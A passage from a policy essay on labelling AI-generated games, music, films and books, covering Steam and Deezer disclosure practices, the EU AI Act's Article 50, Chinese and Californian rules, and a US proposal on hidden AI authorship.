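There is some evidence that human sellers leave when AI work arrives, but it doesn't clearly show why. In 2025 Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated work. The total number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number of human-made ones fell. Goldberg and Lam concluded that the change benefited buyers and hurt human artists.

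Both explanations predict that artists will leave. In a lemons problem, they leave because buyers pay less for every picture, suspecting it might be AI-generated. Under ordinary competition, they leave because buyers like the AI pictures and find them cheaper or better suited to their needs. The benefit to buyers favors the second explanation, because a lemons problem should leave buyers who want human work worse off. But buyers could benefit overall even if a minority can no longer find what they want. People also buy stock images mainly to illustrate something else, such as an advertisement, so they may care less about who made the images than readers care about who wrote a novel.

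There is evidence that AI sellers have entered the book market, but not that they have driven human authors out. By the earlier estimate, about a fifth of recently self-published books are at least 25% AI-generated. If the other four-fifths were all human, the price in the example would be $8.80, well above the $7 that authors need. This comparison is rough because many of the books counted as AI-generated are partly human, and a count of titles ignores how many copies each one sells. Authors who quit may also have other reasons, such as falling advertising income, a new job or the number of books competing for attention.

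A shop could tell the two explanations apart by reliably labeling some kinds of book before others. If suspicion had been lowering the price of human work, that price should rise in the labeled categories, and some authors should return. If cheap AI books had been taking authors' readers, labels would help only those authors whose readers would pay enough extra to cover the higher cost of human writing.

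## Labels on games and music: Steam and Deezer

Valve, the American company that runs Steam, asks developers whether they used AI, while the French music streaming service Deezer tests sound files for it. Both companies show the results to the public, unlike Amazon.

### What Valve asks developers

Developers have to complete a content survey before Steam will release a game, and in January 2024 Valve added a section about AI. Before then, Valve appeared to be rejecting games with AI art. With the change, it aimed to allow the release of "the vast majority of games that use [AI]", according to a statement quoted by GamesHub, so disclosure was partly a condition of being released on Steam.

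The 2024 form divided AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content was anything developers had made with the help of AI tools, such as art, code and sound, which were Valve's examples as quoted by The Decoder. Live-generated content was what a model produced while someone was playing, such as a character's replies, so Valve could not inspect it before release the way it could inspect finished art. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* explains that developers who use live generation must also describe the guardrails that stop the model from producing anything illegal.

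In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule so that developers no longer have to declare AI-powered tools such as code helpers, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. The new form, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, covers content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", including artwork, sound, story and translation. It also covers the game's store page. Developers must answer yes or no. A studio can therefore answer no if it only uses a model to find bugs in its code, but must answer yes if it uses one to draw a banner for its store page.

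This limits required disclosure to what players see and hear, which suits a game people buy for its art or story but suits a puzzle game less well. If a coding agent wrote all the puzzle rules and a person drew the pictures, the developer apparently has nothing to declare, even though AI made the part players wanted. Some developers mention code anyway. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a count of what developers say they used AI for, lists code for 13.9% of released games with a disclosure, although some of those statements may date from before the change.

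Buyers can read much of the developer's answer on the store page, under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". They have to scroll down to find it, so a programmer released a browser extension in February 2026 to save them from scrolling. Steam offers no filter that hides games with a disclosure. The statements also vary in usefulness because developers write their own. We Love It found 1,150 in which developers admit to using AI without naming any use.

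### Half of new games

In October 2026, 49.9% of the games released on Steam disclosed AI content, up from 26.4% a year earlier and 1.7% in January 2024. These figures come from a Reddit user's count of about 63,600 games, reported by 松本 (2026) in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示*. For the year up to December 1, GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives nearly 42% (12,311 of 29,554 games), compared with 22% in 2025 and 12% in 2024. A separate count, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, puts the share at 41.0% for 2026 but only 13.3% for all the games it has checked, because most older games came out before the disclosure rule.

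GaugeDB warns that a game without a disclosure may still use AI. The counts include only what developers disclose, so part of the rise could come from developers being more open about their AI use. But the share nearly doubled in 2026, even though the exemption for coding tools should have lowered it.

People who buy popular games see the notice much less often than these totals suggest. Among 2026 releases, 47% of games with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, but only 14% of those with at least 1,000 did. This may be because small studios have more reason to save money on artists, because the notice puts buyers off, as the sales evidence described earlier suggests, or because large studios are less open about using AI. Some well-known games do carry the notice, including *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*.

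A yes-or-no count also groups together very different uses of AI. In the Reddit user's data, 63% of the disclosing games used AI for art, 30% for text or translation and 21% for music. In 8%, AI content appeared only on the store page.

### Sweeney's objection

The rule's best-known critic is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, whose online shop competes with Steam and had no comparable notice in November 2025. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that he argued that month that game stores have no good reason to tag AI, since developers will use it to make almost every game in future. If every game carries the label, it can't help anyone choose between them.

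Sweeney's prediction was about AI in production, but Valve's label covers AI in the finished content. Two months later, Valve exempted the tools most likely to become universal. Even if every studio used a coding assistant, many could still hire people to draw and write, and their games would carry no label. For now, the label is also close to its most useful as a way to divide the catalog. A shopper avoiding AI could have used it to rule out fewer than 2% of new games in January 2024 and half in October 2026.

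A stronger version of the objection is that as AI use spreads, a missing label becomes less reliable evidence that a game has no AI content. Suppose 500 of 1,000 new games contain AI content and one in ten of the developers using AI doesn't disclose it. Then 550 games have no label, and 500 of them, or 91%, are free of AI content. If 950 games contain AI content and the same proportion goes undisclosed, 145 games have no label and only 50 of them, about a third, are free of it. Anyone looking for human work in that market would need a label for human-made games that is backed by some proof.

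Even if nearly every game used AI for something, the written statement would keep some value, because players could still want to know whether a model had voiced the main character or only translated the menus. That depends on developers describing how they used AI instead of just confirming that they did.

Sweeney has since focused more on the harm to developers. In June 2026 he complained that they have to attach a "Scarlet Letter of AI" to their games (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). In October he called the notice a forced political statement that a "hate mob" would use against its author. He asked whether Valve should make developers disclose their political party too if enough players disliked Democrats or Republicans.

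The complaints that the label stigmatizes developers and that it is meaningless apply at different times. A label can single out developers only while many games don't have it, so the stigma should matter less the more fully Sweeney's prediction comes true. The comparison with politics is partly fair, since a developer's vote and the use of AI pictures could both provoke a boycott, and players may not notice either one. But the AI pictures are part of the game itself, unlike the developer's vote.

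David Goldfarb, founder of the studio The Outsiders, replied that customers have a right to know what they are buying and that they bought *Arc Raiders* anyway. He was less sure about small teams that need AI to survive, writing "Jury's out" (薯泥, 2026, *Epic執行長批Steam強制揭露AI影響開發者生計 Valve多年來阻礙遊戲業發展*). One large studio's success can't settle the question for small teams. Mike Bithell, another developer, called the case for keeping customers less informed "a wild stance". *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey in which 88.4% of game workers supported disclosure, although nearly half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume.

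### How Deezer tags a song

Deezer can label a song without anyone's cooperation. Since the beginning of 2025, its detector has scanned new music for signatures that distinguish synthetic sound from recordings of people. The company has applied for patents on two ways of finding these signatures. It trains the detector on examples from widely used music generators such as Suno and Udio, and can add other generators as examples become available. Deezer says it has also made progress in recognizing music from generators it has no examples of.

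Since June 2025, Deezer has shown listeners a tag on music that its detector classifies as fully AI-generated. It has tagged over 14 million albums, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Deezer also excludes tagged songs from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It has stopped storing high-resolution versions of them, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. In October 2026, it promised to add a switch before the end of the year that also removes tagged songs from search results.

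Deezer's tag doesn't by itself reduce what a song earns per stream, because Deezer withholds royalties only for streams it believes someone has manipulated. But tagged songs never appear in recommendations, so the label also works as a penalty: the musicians will reach fewer people and earn less. Valve's label has no built-in penalty, though customers may avoid games that carry it.

AI uploads to Deezer have grown ninefold in less than two years. The figures below come from Deezer's announcements, some of which Music Business Worldwide covered in *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*.

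| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

News reports often leave out the words "on peak days". *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026), a Reuters article from November, gives the share as more than half of daily uploads.

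### What the 97% means

Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to test whether listeners could identify AI-generated music without a detector. In October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard three tracks and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% "failed", and newspapers around the world reported that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music.

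The 97% figure depends heavily on the scoring. If people had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass, someone tossing a coin for each would fail 87.5% of the time. Listeners could do worse than that without hearing any difference, because most people probably don't guess "human" and "AI" equally often. Two of the three tracks were AI-generated, so someone who can't tell the difference and calls each track AI one time in five would get all three right 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The 97% failure rate is therefore about what one would expect from listeners who hear no difference and assume that most music is human.

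The Independent instead describes the task as picking out the human track. Guessing would then succeed a third of the time, so a 3% success rate would mean that people were badly misled. Deezer's description fits the first reading better.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), the test also used only three samples: two AI-generated rock tracks and an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. As with the eight stories in Lawrence's test, more participants can't make up for so few samples. A different human recording, perhaps one made with modern equipment, might have produced a different percentage.

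In a 2025 survey, 80% of respondents agreed that "100% AI-generated music should be clearly labeled to listeners", and 73% of those who use streaming services wanted to know if a service was recommending such music to them. Fewer streaming users (45%) wanted to filter it out, and 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, so the 80% figure shows how many people want labels but not how strongly they want them.

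Ipsos repeated the survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among streaming users, 41% wanted a filter. Opinions on assistance depended on how the artist used AI. Some 45% would accept it in the production, mixing or mastering of a favorite artist's songs, while 54% would object if the artist made a whole track with little human input. A single "AI-assisted" label would cover much of the range between these two cases, and in the fiction experiments readers penalized a vague mention of AI help about as much as full AI authorship.

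Wendel also reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one such track. These were different groups of people. If both figures held for the same group, at least about 31% of it would be mistaken, because the two figures add up to 131%. Missing one track among thousands is a small mistake, but a listener could hardly have avoided it if their previous service didn't label AI music.

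### Fraudulent streams

Deezer presents its detector as both a defense against fraud and a service to listeners, and the two purposes are easy to confuse. Streaming fraud typically works by adding fake plays. Suppose a service divides €100,000 a month in proportion to plays, and real listeners account for 9 million plays. Someone who adds a million automated plays of his own tracks collects €10,000 that would have gone to other musicians. Those musicians lose the same amount whether a person or a model made his tracks.

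AI does make the scheme easier to hide. A million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but a music generator can supply 10,000 songs, which need only a hundred plays each. Deezer says that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and concludes that fraud is the main reason people upload them. But the percentage measures streams, and most uploads may get hardly any. Fraudsters could therefore account for most of the streams even if most people upload songs for other reasons, such as sharing them with friends.

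AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. If 85% of those are still fraudulent, only about two to five streams in every thousand come from people listening to AI music. That share is a poor measure of demand because Deezer keeps the tracks out of recommendations.

A label can't stop automated plays, because the programs play tracks regardless of who made them. And even if Deezer removed every fake play and withheld payment from every fraudster, a listener could still be unaware that a model had made her favorite song. The case for labeling therefore shouldn't rest on the 85%, and honest musicians who use AI shouldn't have to answer for it. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Deezer announced it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks nobody had played for several months. Neither criterion depends on who made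 the music.

### The Velvet Sundown, Spotify and Bandcamp

The Velvet Sundown shows that how much listeners know about a band can depend on which service they use. The band's albums appeared in June 2025, and its Spotify biography named four members. Deezer, which had just introduced its tags, warned users that AI might have made some of the songs, but Spotify did not. In early July, after weeks of speculation in the press, a new biography described the band as a synthetic music project under human creative direction.

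The Jerusalem Post says that the band gained around one million monthly listeners before people found out. But its audience was much smaller when the press coverage began, so many of those listeners probably arrived while its origin was already in dispute. The earlier listeners were the most clearly misled, because they had enjoyed the songs for some weeks as the work of four musicians. They had no practical way to find out on Spotify, because the only account of the band came from whoever ran it.

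Spotify still relies mainly on the music industry to disclose AI use. In September 2025 it backed a standard from the industry body DDEX that lets record labels and distributors state in a song's credits whether AI contributed to the vocals, instruments or post-production. Spotify said it wouldn't rank songs lower for such a credit, which removes one reason to hide AI use. Its newer "AI Personas" label also depends on what artists disclose. The credits can describe a song that mixes human and AI work far better than Deezer's tag can, but only if the label or distributor fills them in. Spotify users who doubt a credit can turn to Deezer, which since June 2026 has offered a tool that finds AI tracks in playlists from other platforms (Dent, 2026, *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*).

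In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made wholly or in substantial part by AI. It asked users to report music that seemed to break the rule and reserved the right to remove tracks on suspicion. The ban means customers don't have to read labels, but Bandcamp still has to find out who made a song. It also has to decide what counts as "substantial", which is as hard for a song as for Ben's novel.

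| Service | Source of the information | What the audience gets | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | The developer, with a check by Valve | A written statement on the store page | It stays on sale |
| Deezer | A test of the sound file | A tag, with a search filter to follow | It stays available but loses recommendations |
| Spotify | Labels, distributors and artists | Credits and profile labels | It stays available |
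| Bandcamp | Users' reports and Bandcamp's own judgment | No label | Bandcamp removes it |

### Asking compared with testing

Steam relies on developers to be honest, even though one who expects the AI notice to reduce her sales gains by denying that she used AI. Steamworks' *Content Survey*, Valve's guide for developers, says that staff compare the answers with the game and its store page, and in November 2026 Valve confirmed that this review includes AI use. But *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (Dent, 2026) reports that nearly 90 games a day came out on Steam in 2026 and that Valve was changing its release rules to clear a backlog. Reviewers may spot a portrait with an extra finger, but if an AI picture has no such flaws, they have nothing to check the developer's answer against.

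Deezer's test works even on uploaders who would lie about using AI. This matters more in music because so many uploaders of AI tracks seem to be fraudsters, and a form asking them to disclose AI use would mostly collect answers from the honest ones.

The two methods' errors also harm different people. Developers have little reason to claim AI use that didn't happen, so Steam's errors are mostly missing labels, which mislead buyers. A detector can also label a human song as AI. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human tracks a day and its detector were wrong about one in a thousand, it would mislabel 90 a day, or nearly 33,000 a year, and each would lose its place in recommendations. The musicians need a way to appeal, and would probably have to produce the same kind of evidence as an accused novelist, such as early recordings and project files.

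For works made partly with AI, asking the creator is much better than testing the work. A developer can tell Steam that a model translated the menus and a person did everything else. Deezer's filter will not cover songs made with some AI assistance, which its chief executive told Reuters are harder to detect. Deezer's listeners want those songs labeled too.

A dishonest developer can get around Steam's rule by saying nothing. Getting around a detector takes work, but perhaps not much. Suppose a songwriter has a model write the melody and words, then records the song with a band. A program that detects synthetic sound would find none, because the voice and guitars are real. If another songwriter writes a song alone but has a model sing and play it, the detector may tag it as fully AI-generated. Both results would mislead a listener who cares who wrote the song, whereas a form could have separate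 questions about the writing and the performance.

A platform could combine the two approaches by asking every supplier how they used AI, testing the files, and investigating only when a "no" conflicts with the test result. Suppliers who admitted using AI would get an accurate description instead of a generic AI tag, and nobody would lose recommendations because of a detector's result alone. The tests would still miss AI-generated songs re-recorded by people and games with AI pictures good enough to pass for an artist's.

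## The European Union's labelling rule and its treatment of art

Steam, Deezer and the other services chose their own rules, but the European Union also requires some disclosure by law. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has obliged people who make or publish AI-generated work there to tell audiences about certain works. The European Commission, the Union's executive, interprets the article as covering many AI songs and films but not AI-written novels.

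### A mark for machines and a label for people

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, gives separate duties to providers and deployers. Providers are the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, such as OpenAI. They must mark the sound, images, video and text their systems produce so that software can recognize them as AI-generated. Deployers are the people and organizations that use those systems in their work. They must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake or AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest.

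The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares this arrangement to silver hallmarking, with the provider as the assay office that strikes the mark, the deployer as the silversmith who sells the spoon, and the audience as the shopper who turns it over. Unlike the silversmith, who can leave the shopper to find the hallmark, the deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to notice the deployer's label without any special tool.

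Carla, who publishes a model's novels unedited, is a deployer if she regularly earns money from them. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is not a deployer. Neither is a bookshop or streaming service that only distributes other people's work, or a publisher that buys a manuscript without controlling how its author used AI. The guidelines encourage distributors to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. Much of the information about AI use could therefore be lost before a work reaches its audience, without anyone breaking this rule.

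### Dates and fines

The European Union amended the AI Act shortly before Article 50 began to apply. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The law kept the deployers' date at August 2 but gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, an extension that has now ended.

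Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they generated before August 2, so the Velvet Sundown's albums from June 2025 need no label. The rule for texts is stricter. An article on a matter of public interest needs a label if it came out after that date, even if a model wrote it earlier.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small businesses the limit is the lower of the two. A musician whose business takes in €50,000 a year from AI songs could therefore be fined at most €1,500. If labelling the songs cut her sales by a tenth, or €5,000, she would lose less by hiding her use of AI and paying one fine, even if she were certain to be caught.

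### How a mark gets lost

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, describes how to carry out both duties. The European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. For images, sound and video, it calls for providers to use two layers of marking. The first is metadata, a record inside the file with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is an invisible or inaudible watermark in the picture or sound itself.

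Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and some websites strip metadata from uploaded files. A watermark can survive copying because it is part of the content, though heavy editing may damage it. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for text and exempts very short passages.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the software uses each word to divide the possible next words into two halves, and nudges the model to favor one half. A person unaware of this will pick a favored word about half the time. If the model does so 70% of the time, a 200-word passage will contain about 140 favored words instead of 100. Fewer than one in ten million human passages would contain that many by chance.

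This watermark survives retyping, but rewriting weakens it. If Ben replaces half the sentences in a model's draft, the count of favored words falls to about 120. About one human passage in 350 would score that high by chance, so the result is no longer safe evidence against him. A whole novel gives much stronger evidence. After the same amount of rewriting, 100,000 words would contain about 60,000 favored ones, while a human novel of that length would rarely exceed 50,000 by more than a few hundred. Ben could still remove the pattern by having a second, unmarked model paraphrase every sentence. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can often switch the watermark off.

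Readers may not be able to check for the mark. The code lets providers restrict the detection tool for plain text to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to people who may see the content. A bookshop with access to the tool could scan novels and tell customers the result, but the law doesn't require it to.

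The marking duty also has an exception for standard editing, such as Anna's use of a model to correct her spelling. The exception probably doesn't cover Dana, who has a model improve every paragraph of her own draft, because the guidelines require a mark when rewriting changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The guidelines seem stricter than Amazon about Dana's book, but they are more lenient about AI translations, which they count as minor alterations that need no mark.

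### Four works under the rule

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if its publisher did not intend to deceive anyone.

| Work | Must the deployer tell the audience? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written novel | No | Text can't be a deepfake, and the text rule doesn't cover novels |
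| AI song in an invented voice | Probably, in a light form | Listeners may believe that a real person is singing |
| AI song in a real singer's voice | Yes, in a light form | The song imitates a real person |
| Photorealistic AI film | Yes, in a light form, if it has AI actors | Viewers may take the actors for real people |

The song in a real singer's voice is the easiest case, since a cloned voice is a standard example of a deepfake. Labelling the song doesn't make it lawful, because the singer may still have a claim under laws that protect people's voices, personal data or copyright.

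An invented voice is a harder case because the definition refers to "existing" people. The guidelines extend that word to anyone who could plausibly exist. They also base authenticity partly on how something was made, including whether real people took part. A new band that posed as four musicians, as the Velvet Sundown did, would probably meet both tests. The Commission's advice on its labeling icons, reposted in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives "fully AI-composed music or art" as an example of content to label, but notes that a lighter duty may apply. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the Court of Justice could decide that an invented singer isn't an existing person.

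The guidelines also count AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as a deepfake, but the same kind of imitation in prose needs no label. If someone published a fine-tuned model's imitation of Han Kang, Article 50 would not entitle readers to learn that a model wrote it. An audiobook publisher that passed off an AI narrator as a person would have to disclose that the narrator was AI, but not that AI had also written the novel.

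For films, the labelling duty depends on what AI generated. Before the final code appeared, the law firm Wiggin asked what studios should do when they recreate a dead actor or make a living one look younger. The guidelines list both as deepfakes that get the lighter duty, and they treat fully AI-generated actors as likely to mislead viewers. They don't require a label for real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city, or for ordinary special effects.

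A film can therefore be entirely AI-generated and need no label. The guidelines give the example of a video of mice arguing about cheese, which isn't a deepfake because nobody would believe it. A photorealistic feature film about the mice would presumably need no label either. The rule wouldn't help a viewer find out whether animators had made the film, because the rule is mainly about whether people will mistake what they see for something real.

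### What artists have to disclose

Article 50 limits the disclosure duty for deepfakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated or altered content, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

The code exempts artistic works from its usual rules on where disclosures must appear, and those rules show why artists might need the exemption. An audio deepfake must normally begin with a spoken disclaimer or a recognizable sound, with reminders at intervals where appropriate, so someone playing twenty AI songs would hear at least twenty disclosures. A video deepfake must normally carry a visible label at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals.

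The code gives artists little to follow. The signatories' promise about art, as Munch (2026) summarizes it in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, largely repeats the law's wording. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there is no detailed guidance on what the flexible regime should look like. The guidelines, published a month later, still leave the choice to case-by-case assessment.

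Even for art, the disclosure must be clear and must reach people no later than their first exposure to the work. A notice in a film's opening credits would probably meet this requirement, but one that appears only in the closing credits would probably come too late. A song's credits might be enough if listeners can see them easily, but not if they have to search through several menus. Steam's AI notice might not be prominent enough for a game that contains deepfakes, because shoppers have to scroll down to find it.

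In several of the experiments described earlier, people enjoyed a work less simply because they believed AI had made it. If this counted as hampering enjoyment, which the law forbids, every effective label would break the rule. The more sensible reading is that the law forbids intrusive notices but allows the information in them to reduce enjoyment.

The work's artistic nature must also be obvious to the people who see it. A satirical picture of a politician can qualify, but a realistic AI video of a consumer demonstrating a product can't if its only purpose is to sell the product. When a deepfake both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling duty applies. A documentary-maker who invents footage of a real event therefore can't avoid a prominent label by calling the film art.

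### Why the text rule leaves out novels

Deployers have to label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. The guidelines give AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text outside the rule. They don't discuss realistic novels about war or migration. Such novels may influence public debate, but they aren't normally published to inform people of facts. The guidelines do require a label for a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed.

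The publisher of the climate book could leave the label off if two conditions were met. A competent person must have reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, or an editor must have had real control over it. A person or company must also take legal responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check isn't enough, and neither is an editor's approval if AI substantially rewrites the article afterwards. Under the guidelines, publishers should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

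The exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that a text may be unreliable. Once a competent editor has checked an article on diets, its readers have less need for the warning. But an editor's review can't satisfy a process preference. Carla could hire an excellent editor to check every chapter, and a model would still have written the book. So if the Union extended the text rule to novels but kept the exemption, most novels from established publishers could avoid the label.

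### China and California

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, go much further. AI services must put hidden marks in the metadata of the files they produce, and services that write text or produce realistic voices, images or video must also add a visible or audible notice. People who post AI-generated work online must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and add their own notice. If they find traces of AI in a work that has no mark or declaration, they must label it as suspected AI.

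The Chinese measures have no exception for art. If Carla posted her novel on a Chinese fiction site, she would have to declare it, and readers should see a label. Users can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible notice, but they then become responsible for labelling it when they publish it. This system gives readers more information than the European one, but it also has platforms act on suspicion. That could harm a writer like Janny Wurts, whose own prose struck readers as AI-generated.

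California's AI Transparency Act puts most of its duties on technology companies. The state passed it in 2024 and later moved its start to August 2, 2026. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users must place hidden disclosures in images, video and sound, and provide a free detection tool. They must also give users the option of a visible label. The act doesn't cover text, and it exempts services that offer only their own films, television, games or similar entertainment. From 2027, large online platforms that find information in a file about its origin must let people see it.

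| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must tell the audience | Deployers | AI services, platforms and people who post | No one who publishes a work, though large platforms must show origin data from 2027 |
| What the audience sees | An icon, caption or spoken notice on deepfakes and some texts | A notice on or beside AI-generated work | A label if the maker chooses one |
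| AI-written novel | No label | Label | Outside the act |
| Treatment of art | A lighter duty for deepfakes | The same duty as for other work | An exemption for some entertainment services |

### Whether art should have been spared

The guidelines connect the lighter duty to freedom of expression and of the arts. A government that requires a notice on a film is interfering with the film, even if the notice is accurate. The case for a lighter duty is also stronger for fiction than for news, because audiences don't expect the events of an invented story to have happened. The Commission mainly wants Article 50 to reduce the risks of impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and a fantasy novel does little to increase them.

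The worry about spoiling a work is a good reason not to interrupt a song or put an icon over an actor's face, but it doesn't justify leaving out novels. Books are among the easiest works to label without affecting the reading experience, because the label can go on the copyright page or in the online description. Leaving them out therefore has to rest on the view that hidden AI authorship of fiction isn't the kind of deception the law should prevent.

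Many readers would disagree, since most respondents to the German survey described earlier wanted labels on books made with AI. Someone reading an AI-generated storm warning mostly wants to know whether a storm is coming, and can compare the warning with another forecast. But a reader who wants a novel by a person can't tell from the text whether a person wrote it. Article 50 requires a label on the unreviewed storm warning but not on the novel, so it leaves out the readers who care most about origin.

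A narrow rule avoids some difficult decisions. If novels had to be labelled, a regulator would have to decide whether Ben's and Dana's books count as AI-generated, and might need their drafts to enforce the rule. But the Union already accepts similar difficulties with music, where a songwriter may combine an AI voice with her own words. Enforcement problems alone would not easily justify requiring a label for the invented singer of a song but not for the invented author of a memoir.

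Other laws may give readers some protection. European consumer law forbids sellers to mislead buyers about a product's main characteristics, so a publisher that falsely advertised a novel as human-written would take a legal risk. Silence is less clearly misleading, because buyers would have to show that human authorship is a main characteristic of a novel. Article 50 also allows other disclosure duties in European or national law, so a member state could try to require labels on AI-written novels. An American proposal would go further by penalizing hidden AI authorship.

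## A proposal to penalise hidden AI authorship in the United States

In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Jacob Noti-Victor, a professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, proposes that American law penalise hiding AI authorship in novels, songs and films. He argues that producers have financial reasons to hide their use of AI, while many consumers want to know about it. In his view, that wish deserves respect because part of art's social value depends on people having made it, so hiding AI use harms these consumers even if they enjoy the work. He does not object to AI art whose sellers are open about it.

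### Why producers keep quiet

After the protests over the *Secret Invasion* credits, Marvel explained that AI was only one of its artists' tools and that no artist had lost a job. The studio would not have needed to explain this if the director had never mentioned AI.

Copyright gives producers another reason not to disclose their use of AI. American copyright law protects only what a human created, so anyone may copy the parts of a work that a model produced. Publishers can still make money from uncopyrighted material, as they do from Jane Austen's novels, so Noti-Victor goes too far in writing that AI-generated material can't be monetized. But a studio couldn't stop a rival from printing its AI-generated character on T-shirts. That matters more to a company hoping to license the character for twenty years than to a novelist who finishes a book every two days.

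The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to change this rule. He applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with his AI system named as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), the government had urged the justices not to take the case, while people on both sides of the debate had asked them to clarify the law.

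Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture, so his defeat leaves open how much a person must contribute. Jason Allen's case concerns that question. He typed at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had made. He sued, and a federal court in Colorado had not ruled by late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

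An American author owns the copyright in her sentences as soon as she writes them, but she has to register the work before she can sue anyone for copying it. Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has told applicants to identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what a person contributed. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that prompts alone don't currently give a user enough control over the output to make her its author. She can still own the copyright in text of hers that remains visible in the output, or in a creative arrangement of generated pieces. Under these rules, Anna has nothing to declare because her model only corrected her spelling, while Ben must identify the sentences he kept from his model.

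Unlike Amazon, the Office publishes these declarations in records that anyone can search. An honest applicant therefore gives up protection for part of the work and makes the reason public.

The Office usually takes applicants at their word, and it made two of its best-known refusals because it learned of the AI use elsewhere. It first registered Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in full, then saw social media posts about making the pictures with Midjourney and cut the protection back to the text and the arrangement. Allen hadn't mentioned AI in his application, but his prize had made national news. Someone who also kept quiet in public might have kept a full registration. *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* (2025), from the law firm Duane Morris, nevertheless advises companies to declare both the human and the AI parts. A knowingly false statement on the form can bring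 a fine of up to $2,500 and may make the registration useless in court.

### Shared humanity

Since Noti-Victor accepts that consumers' process preferences don't by themselves oblige the law to act, he needs a further argument for taking them seriously.

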